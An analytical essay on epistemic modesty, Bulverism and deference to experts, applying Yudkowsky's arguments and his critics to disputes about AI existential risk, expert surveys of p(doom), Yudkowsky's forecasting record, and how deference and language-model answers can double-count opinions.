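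Scott Alexander came closest to accusing Yudkowsky of offering motives in place of an answer. In his Slate Star Codex review, he complained that the book never properly addressed the claim that the outside view is often useful. He imagined that John, who has never taken a mathematics class, announces a proof that P = NP, which would settle a famous problem in computer science. People reply that the proof is probably wrong. Alexander knew Yudkowsky didn't think they were really saying that John has too little status to be allowed a proof, but he wondered whether Yudkowsky called such a reply status regulation only when it was mistaken. If so, it would be simpler to say that people have a rule of thumb that usually works and sometimes misapply it.

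Yudkowsky's partial answer is to name signs of the emotion that don't depend on who is right, such as indignation at the attempt itself or refusal to run an easy test. Somebody could be right about John's proof and still be angry with him for trying. But a person who calmly says the proof is probably wrong shows none of these signs, and Alexander's explanation fits that person better.

The chapter's explanation is easier to defend when it is applied to people who have offered no argument to answer. Yudkowsky says that modesty can be an explicit principle or a series of small flinches away from painful thoughts, and that the flinches cause most of the harm. The programmer who wanted three months of practice before risking an interview hadn't offered a theory of peer disagreement. It makes sense to suggest fear as the reason in a case like that, although the suggestion may turn out to be wrong.

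Yudkowsky also warns against the "fallacy fallacy", the mistake of rejecting a conclusion because someone argued for it badly. Some people may well revere the stock market, for example, but that doesn't make it easier to beat. He says he would commit the same fallacy if he tried to make all humility suspect as bad reasoning.

In a note to the same passage, he says that he could make any major scientific belief look like some fallacy or other, and that this would prove very little. This sensible warning also applies to his own argument from the resemblance between modesty and status regulation. He allows himself to be suspicious as long as evidence can still change his mind. By that standard, the resemblance is a reason to examine modesty more closely, but his case has to rest mainly on the earlier chapters.

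Near the end, Yudkowsky applies the explanation to a friend, John, who had thought that the Bank of Japan must have good hidden reasons for its policy. He asks whether John thought so because the bank was powerful and Yudkowsky was not an economist. He reports that writing this left a bad taste in his mouth. He says that people willing to bet on their beliefs shouldn't spend most of their time psychologising one another and should instead be winning money from him, as his friend later did in a bet about an AI benchmark. Both of them then lost money to other friends by betting against Donald Trump's election in 2016.

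A bet avoids the problem, because it pays the same whatever the winner's motives were. Bets can settle questions about benchmarks and elections. But a single bet can't settle whether Adam should move to the midpoint after hearing Beatrice's opinion, because that is a question about a rule.

### "How are you better?"

Gregory Lewis asks anyone who explains away expert opinion whether their explanation is Bulverism. His discussion offers the best available test of whether such an explanation applies to only one side.

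Suppose you show that the experts in some field have a poor record of prediction. Unless your own record is better, you are only their equal in prediction, and they still know more about the subject. Similarly, if you show that political ideology distorts economics, it probably distorts the views of amateur economists too, and the professionals keep their other advantages.

Even if a bias affects the experts and not you, it may be too small to make you more reliable than they are. Drug companies want favourable results, but these are easier to get with a drug that works, so their research is still some evidence of whether it does. Discrediting a whole profession may also not be enough, because other people's views may matter too. Somebody who thinks that professional philosophers are hopelessly compromised about consciousness should look at what intelligent outsiders who have thought hard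 about it believe. If the outsiders don't share that person's confidence either, that person still needs a reason to trust their own judgment over other people's.

Gregory Lewis adds that most cranks have a story about why the establishment refuses to listen, so having such a story is not a good sign. He is most suspicious of explanations so general that they leave the person giving them with no peers.

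Yudkowsky has an answer to the question "How are you better?", since he says he doesn't feel the urge to regulate other people's status. If that is true, this bias affects some of his opponents but not him. But he also says he can envy a person's car, resent a bad person's big house, and want the respect that status brings. Those feelings could make someone favour a theory that lets them overrule the experts. Alexander described the book as, among other things, "a self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance". In the chapter, Yudkowsky offers two motives for modesty but doesn't consider what motives people might have for rejecting it.

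This falls short of Yudkowsky's own advice. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky tells readers to spend most of their thinking on the subject itself, and to be even-handed when they compare their own mental failings with other people's. Alexander has met people who find it hard to be even-handed. They agree when he reminds them that most people's political views are badly skewed, but when he adds that they should therefore be less certain of their own, they reply that they get their facts from Vox, a news site that backs everything up with statistics.

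Yudkowsky's other answer is that people who read a book like his are probably more rational than average. Alexander agreed but found this unsatisfying. He compared the argument to a book that tells its readers they are great at investing and should buy lots of stocks, but is sent only to Warren Buffett. The advice may suit its intended reader, but it doesn't help other readers find out whether it applies to them.

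The charge of one-sidedness therefore fits the chapter best. Yudkowsky gives less weight to the opinions of modest people because of fear and status, but he makes no matching adjustment to the opinions of contrarians, himself included. This doesn't show that he is wrong about fear and status.

### The 2023 dispute over personal attacks

In August 2023 a blogger who writes as omnizoid, and who had admired Yudkowsky a couple of years earlier, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that he was often badly and confidently wrong. The post began with the blogger's disillusionment and complaints about Yudkowsky's influence, including that he had undermined trust in experts, before giving examples from the philosophy of consciousness and decision theory. Yudkowsky objected that omnizoid had broken a "basic rule of epistemic conduct" by putting the personal attacks before the points that were supposed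 to justify them.

Omnizoid's post argued that readers should trust Yudkowsky less because of his alleged mistakes. It didn't explain his opinions by his motives, and this form of argument is reasonable if the mistakes are real. Many commenters thought the examples were poor. One noted that omnizoid presented Yudkowsky as defying an expert consensus in each case, when experts were divided and he had taken one side.

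Zack M. Davis, who writes on LessWrong, also thought omnizoid's post was bad but denied that the rule exists. He argued that writers often state a conclusion before their reasons. If good reasoning requires the conclusion to come last when it criticises an author, someone should be able to explain why this leads to more accurate beliefs and why it doesn't apply to other conclusions. Davis also pointed to a 2007 post with much the same structure, in which Yudkowsky warned readers about the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. A defender replied that Gould was dead by then and that the 2007 post mostly described his standing among biologists, so it contained few disputed arguments that could have come first.

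The most careful defence in the comments applied the rule to thinking rather than writing. The commenter argued that you should judge people's ideas before you judge the people, and that a piece of writing that starts with the person is some evidence that its author's thinking did too. The commenter compared this to the legal idea of an appearance of impropriety, which lawyers must avoid even when they have done nothing wrong. But omnizoid had read and liked Yudkowsky's work for some time before turning against it, so in this case the order of writing was a poor guide to the order of thinking. An author who began by disliking modest people could likewise present the arguments first, so the order of Yudkowsky's chapters is only weak evidence about how he reached his view of them.

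Another commenter defended the rule on the grounds that more people read the beginning of a post than the end, so if the attack comes first, more people will see it than will see the support for it. The commenter added that even readers who know they haven't yet seen an argument may come away with a worse impression of the person. A commenter on the other side argued that writing which holds back its conclusion is harder to follow, and that a clear statement at the start makes a mistaken claim easier to criticise.

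The point about readers seems right, and it is a good reason for care when a claim is both damaging and disputed. But it concerns what people read and remember, so it supports Davis's view that the rule is not one of logic. One participant suggested a compromise in which an author opens with "I believe that this person did this", so that readers know where the post is going, and tells them they should believe it too only after presenting the evidence.

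## Motives and deference in disputes about AI risk

Most people who want to know whether AI could destroy humanity have to decide whom to trust, because few can check the technical arguments and the specialists who can check them disagree. Experience won't settle the question in time, since nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Insiders give a best guess, which they call p(doom), but some mean literal extinction by "doom" and others mean something broader.

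Their guesses cover almost the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with him for work on deep learning, at 10–20%. Yudkowsky's guess is above 95%.

### What deferring to the experts would imply

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 of the researchers answered a version about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5%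 and their mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Someone who defers to these researchers still has to choose which average to use. Gregory Lewis's plain averaging gives 16%, because a minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up. The median is less than a third of that. With either average, a modest person would think AI far more dangerous than LeCun does and far less dangerous than Yudkowsky does.

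Grace and colleagues warn that these researchers are experts in AI research, not in prediction. The researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. They gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals, and 27 to solve long-standing open problems. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forecaster's post, describes "revolutionary AI-driven breakthroughs across mathematics and computer science" since mid-2025, so the researchers' timelines for mathematics were much too long.

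In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger survey, with 4,260 responses that they had collected in mid-2024. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. These results seem calmer than the earlier survey's but don't contradict them, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

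O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Katja Grace, who led that survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that 15% of the people her team contacted had responded, against 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed responses from 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited.

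The most recent forecasts suggest that deferring to experts also requires a view about how fast AI will progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

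The choice of experts matters even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* brought together 22 people who disagreed. The worried participants, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly forecasters with excellent records on other questions, put it at 0.12%. Gregory Lewis's case of explosives specialists and physicists disagreeing about a bomb has the same structure, except that nobody has yet built the kind of AI in dispute here.

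### Are sceptical researchers peers?

Gregory Lewis faced this problem in the comments under his 2017 essay. One commenter had found the arguments of sceptical AI researchers very weak and proposed to stop counting them as peers on AI risk. The commenter complained that modesty would move people closer to the researchers' view than the researchers' arguments justified.

Lewis replied that you would have to weigh how much each side knew about AI, which he called tricky. He was still willing to move towards the more sceptical researchers' view, even where their reasons seemed poor, because deferring to experts generally works better than deferring to non-experts. In the same discussion he counted AI as the one big success of the rationalist community, the circle of writers and readers around Yudkowsky's work. He can hold both views because he thinks successful contrarians are still wrong more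 often than not.

Another commenter doubted that the gap between AI researchers and worried outsiders was as wide as others in the exchange assumed. In a survey from the time, researchers gave much the same probabilities as those outsiders to events such as an explosive acceleration in AI progress. In this commenter's view, the main difference was that the researchers ignored any risk below about 10%. According to AI Impacts, the median probability of extinction or something similar has been at least 5% in every survey in its series since 2016. A reader in 2017 who deferred to the whole field, and not just to its outspoken sceptics, would therefore already have had reason to take the danger seriously.

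### Yudkowsky's track record

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay that treated human extinction as virtually certain and recommended dying "with dignity". The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel thought many readers were frightened mainly because Yudkowsky was. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* he argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

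Garfinkel gave six examples, beginning with two predictions that had plainly failed. Until at least 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI more capable than humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Two other examples were more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, writing an AI that would improve itself and transform the world almost at once. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have since driven progress. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's early arguments had too many gaps to support his estimate at the time of a roughly 50% chance of doom. The last two charges were that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on a theorem about rational choice,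 and that he had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had already disavowed his work from before 2003. In a separate discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he claimed that events since his debate with Hanson had supported his views more than Hanson's, and that he had recognised the importance of AI earlier than most people in effective altruism.

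Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to Garfinkel's method because people who break new ground make big claims and get some of them wrong, while many people with a clean record have never made a big claim. He thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but wanted readers to correct for that and then take his overall picture of the problem seriously. Suppose a project is worth funding only if Yudkowsky is right about a few things, which Yudkowsky considers 90% likely and everyone else 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's 90% and give the result 30% of the weight. The estimate becomes 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%, which is only twice what it would be if you ignored Yudkowsky.

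Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that the stakes are often much larger than a factor of two. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If that figure is right, work to prevent human extinction by a pandemic matters in only one possible future in 10,000, while at 50% it keeps half its value. Ngo's advice suits a researcher looking for ideas, but someone who has to divide a budget between pandemics and AI also needs the probability of doom. Garfinkel had that second reader in mind.

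Garfinkel later said he had not properly defended his main claim, because he never weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his early insight and long experience. He also said he should have explained that he chose the examples because they came to mind first, and that he would have qualified or dropped the one about rational choice. But he still thought the nanotechnology prediction was revealing, because it so closely resembled the current one about AI. He added that being first to an idea can itself be a sign of overconfidence, because a person may be early by accepting the idea before the evidence supports it.

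Garfinkel asked how much Yudkowsky's word should count for people who can't assess the arguments. Judging someone's record in this way isn't Bulverism, and neither was omnizoid's attempt a year later. Garfinkel didn't attribute Yudkowsky's views to a motive or infer that they were false, and he had discussed the arguments themselves elsewhere, including in a long 2020 interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

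Six embarrassing predictions are a weak sample, because someone who got ninety out of a hundred bold predictions right could still have made them. A fair test would score all of Yudkowsky's predictions alongside those of the people readers might trust instead, including the researchers who expected to wait 22 years for publishable theorems.

One commenter didn't want a culture in which people attack someone's credibility instead of engaging with the arguments. Garfinkel largely agreed, but made an exception for people with little time. If he had only ten hours to think about the dangers of nanotechnology, he might spend most of them working out whom to trust.

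### Modesty as a diagnosis

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Ngo held a long written discussion about the difficulty of making very capable AI safe. Ngo pressed Yudkowsky on what his theory predicted and why anyone should be confident in it. When they failed to agree, Yudkowsky repeatedly attributed the disagreement to modest epistemology.

A commenter on the discussion called this diagnosis "clearly incorrect". The commenter thought the two men meant different kinds of thing by a theory, and that Yudkowsky had noticed they were talking past each other but misidentified the cause. The commenter wanted him to explain how he had arrived at his intuitions, so that others could examine the method. Ngo doubted that this would help. Yudkowsky had already written a great deal about how to think and much less about the technical problems of AI safety, and Ngo believed that people develop good intuitions by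 working through many such problems. Unfortunately, he added, researchers in this field rarely get a signal that they are on the right track.

The commenter's view is more convincing than Yudkowsky's. Asking what a theory predicts is an ordinary way to test it, and doesn't involve deferring to anybody. Ngo is also unlikely to believe in modesty, since he ended one of his comments on Garfinkel's post by adapting Cato's line about Carthage to say that modest epistemology must be destroyed. Yudkowsky's diagnosis was of a mistaken method rather than a motive, so it wasn't quite Bulverism, but it similarly replaced Ngo's question about evidence with a question about what was wrong with Ngo.

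### Motives in the debate of 2025 and 2026

Either side of the AI debate can explain the other by its interests. Warnings can bring attention, donations and regulations that keep out competitors, while reassurance can protect salaries and reputations. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that AI models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". A suspicious listener could call that advertising, but could also have accused Altman of protecting his sales if he had said the models were ordinary and harmless.

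O'Donovan and colleagues make a general argument from interest, that people should be sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology while having "political or financial stakes" in it. They also complain that a few powerful voices dominate the debate with extreme promises and threats. Both points apply to optimists and pessimists. They support their position with survey results, which are good evidence of what researchers care about. But O'Donovan and colleagues don't examine the arguments that AI could escape human control, which could be sound even if only 3% of researchers put the danger first.

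Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put such arguments to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An article by Ananya Karanam, who co-wrote the survey, illustrates how critics responded to such warnings. She described many computer scientists as "fixated" on the long-term threat, and contrasted the headlines about AI "doomers" with what the 4,000 researchers had said. "Fixated" suggests a psychological fault, but the contrast relies mostly on the number of researchers. It is an appeal to expert opinion, which a modest reader should take into account, but it doesn't address the arguments for expecting extinction.

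The 2023 survey drew a more specific suspicion, that Grace's team wanted results that would please its funders. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which covered the survey in early 2024, discussed effective altruism's growing focus on AI and the critics who say that speculative dangers distract from present harms such as discrimination. In her 2025 reply to criticisms of the survey, Grace agreed that funding is a reasonable concern. But she wrote that money for this work had been easy to find, and that much of it went to paying respondents so that people without strong views would take part too. She argued that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias in order to feel obliged to create it.

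Her better answer was that respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or something similar. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have built a career or a reputation on it, so the ambitions of people committed to worrying about AI can't explain the result.

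The suspicion that optimists are protecting their income can be tested in the same way. O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits the suspicion. But company researchers also complained more often about hype (7% against 4%) and lost jobs (9% against 7%), and people defending their employers would be unlikely to make those complaints. In Grace's survey, researchers in industry and in universities both gave a median of at least 5% for extinction or something similar. Income may affect how some researchers talk about risk, but these figures give little evidence that it determines their estimates.

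Campaigners against superintelligence also appeal to motives, but to explain actions rather than beliefs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that Elon Musk joined the race because he believed it would happen with or without him. A company that fears the outcome can't stop the others by stopping alone. This explains why someone might build a technology they consider dangerous, and it doesn't require anyone's opinion to be false. The same proposal answers sceptics partly by citing expert opinion, including the 2023 survey, so deference can support concern about AI as well as calm.

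Researchers' calm may also have a cause other than self-interest. One participant in a discussion of *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* was struck by how little alarm AI researchers show in public, given that around half of them see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Another questioned whether the survey figures should count as all-things-considered beliefs. If a researcher reports 10% as their own impression but puts the risk much lower after considering what colleagues think, their calm is consistent with their beliefs and doesn't need to be explained by a motive.

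### Counting the same opinion twice

The survey asked researchers for a probability but not which kind it was, and this affects what a reader can learn by averaging the answers. Beatrice misled Charlie a little by giving a figure that already included Adam's opinion. The distortion can be much larger when many people defer to one famous person.

Suppose a well-known writer puts the chance of doom at 90%, while nine other people who study the question each arrive at 5%. The average of the ten is 13.5%. Now suppose each of the nine moves halfway towards the writer and reports 47.5%. The average rises to almost 52%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The writer's opinion now has a weight of 55% in the average instead of 10%, and a newcomer would see ten people who seem to agree that the danger is great. Deference to a famous optimist would hide a real danger in the same way.

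*My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives both an inside-view estimate of 42.22% and an all-things-considered estimate of 17.42%. Nobody can justify two decimal places, but readers can average the first number with other people's estimates and compare it with the second to see how far the author defers. Reporting both also makes it easier to judge records fairly. Ngo pointed out that people who state only their all-things-considered beliefs will look more accurate than people who state their own impressions, even if those impressions supplied the ideas that everyone else later relied on. Readers who then defer to whoever looks most accurate will be relying on people who were themselves deferring to others.

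Language models are a new source of repetition. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 of them the survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo the training data, including published polls of experts, and that they may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

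A statistical formula shows roughly how little such agreement adds. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ, n answers are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for these models, but if it were 0.5, all 241 would be worth about two independent opinions.
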